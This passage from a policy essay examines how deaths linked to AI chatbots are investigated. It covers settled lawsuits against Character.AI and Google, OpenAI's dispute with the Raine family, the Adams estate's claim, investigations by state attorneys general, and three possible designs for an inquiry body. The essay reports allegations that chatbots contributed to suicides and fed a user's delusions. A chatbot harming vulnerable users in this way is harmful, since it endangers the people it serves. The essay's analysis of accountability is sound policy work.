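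In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court filings did not disclose the terms. The families were entitled to settle, but no judge or jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to any of the deaths. A company cannot settle an inquest, because the coroner must reach a conclusion whatever the company and the family agree.

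The lawsuits may have made the product safer without a verdict. In October 2025, while the cases were pending, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators, so it is impossible to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

OpenAI has contested the allegations against it. In the case brought by Adam Raine's parents, it argued that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibited people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited all users from bypassing its safeguards. It filed the chat transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. This protected the family's privacy, but it also kept the public from checking either side's account of the conversations.

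A lawsuit can also require the family to disclose evidence. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, as well as any eulogies, photographs and videos. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. A defendant may have a legitimate reason to seek evidence of a teenager's other troubles, and a coroner would ask about them too. But a coroner does not risk having to pay damages, and can decide that a particular request would be intrusive and of little use.

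Relatives of someone killed by a chatbot user can find it even harder to see the evidence. Suzanne Adams was 83 when her son, the 56-year-old man in The Wall Street Journal's report, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that December over ChatGPT's alleged part in his delusions. He had posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT online, but according to the lawsuit, OpenAI had declined to give the estate the rest. He was the account holder, so his mother's relatives had no obvious right to his messages until a court ordered their release. An inquest into her death would have treated the messages as evidence about how she died.

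### What state attorneys general can add

State attorneys general can investigate a company without waiting for a family to sue. They can usually demand documents before they file a case, and they can require the company to change its product as a condition of a settlement.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware were already reviewing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure when the Raine and Adams deaths became public. In September 2025 they wrote to the company about both cases and said that whatever safeguards were in place had not worked, an opinion no court had tested. The next month they allowed the restructuring on conditions that included keeping a safety committee under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. They had this influence because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and would not have it over every AI company.

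Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. One of its subjects was the use of ChatGPT by the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Within weeks Uthmeier also opened a criminal investigation. Opening these investigations shows only that he thought there was something to look into. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime.

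For families, these investigations are a poor substitute for an inquest. Relatives have no right to see the documents or question the staff, and the evidence generally stays confidential unless the state files a lawsuit or publishes a settlement. Most state attorneys general are elected and may gain from announcing an investigation whether or not it produces results.

### Three ways to treat the evidence

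An AI inquiry body could hold a public hearing in which families take part, as at an inquest. The best argument for this is that families, who have the strongest reason to doubt the company's explanation, can question it themselves. At Molly Russell's inquest, an executive from Meta had to defend the company's view of particular posts in front of Molly's family and the press. A written report might have recorded the same view, but it would not have shown how well the executive could defend it under questioning.

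The best argument against a public hearing is that the company will send its most careful witnesses. An employee who objected to a product's release, or whose manager overruled her, has little reason to volunteer to testify if the family's lawyers are taking notes for a claim against her employer. A public hearing also exposes the dead person's private writing, which may include remarks about relatives in the courtroom, to anyone who attends.

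A closed safety investigation would take protected statements, as HSSIB does in English health care, and publish its conclusions. This could work well for questions that cannot be settled from documents. A log may show that a company rejected a stricter safeguard, but only the people at the meeting know whether they did so because it would annoy users, because a test had failed or because nobody had time to build it. Future users need to know the reason because it determines what would stop the company from making the same decision again.

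In a closed investigation, however, the family would have to trust officials without seeing their evidence. This is hard to justify when the company under investigation supplies most of that evidence. The protection would also stop at the border, as British Columbia's does, so staff in San Francisco might be no more open than they would be in public.

The remaining design would separate facts from candid interviews. The family would get the conversation with the AI system, the model version, the safety alerts, the test results and the record of who decided what, and the public would get a redacted version. Interviews about why people acted as they did would stay protected, though investigators could use them to reach their published conclusions.

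Suppose software flagged a man's account three weeks before he died, a reviewer recommended sending it to a crisis team, and her manager closed the case. The man's family would see the alert, the recommendation and the time the manager closed the case. They could use all of these in a lawsuit and ask the court to let them question both employees. They would not see the interview in which the reviewer explained that her team had a target for closing cases quickly. The published report could still state that the target existed and recommend abolishing it.

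Giving the family the factual records but keeping candid opinions confidential would deprive them of little that they could prove by other means, and might give investigators an explanation that nobody would offer in public. The main objection is that facts and candid opinions are hard to separate. If an email criticising a company target counts as a record, the family would get it, and staff may learn to stop writing such emails. If it counts as an opinion, the company could try to withhold much of its history by calling that opinion too. The family would also have to accept conclusions based mainly on interviews with witnesses they could not challenge.

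A strict rule can meet the first part of this objection. Protection should apply only to what people tell the investigators, never to documents that existed before the investigation began. Some staff may then write less down, but the prospect of lawsuits already gives them a reason to. A judge could release an interview if there were good evidence that the witness had lied. To reduce the second problem, the report should make clear which conclusions depend on protected interviews, so the family knows which ones they could test only through a lawsuit.

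On balance, the split is the best of the three for AI-linked deaths, because records hold most of the important evidence and the inquiry would need candid interviews mainly to learn the reasons behind decisions. But the split would not keep the inquiry out of the family's lawsuit. A company would still have good reason to dispute every published fact, and the family would still need a lawyer who understood the records. The inquiry could stay clear of blame only in the sense that it would not decide who should pay.
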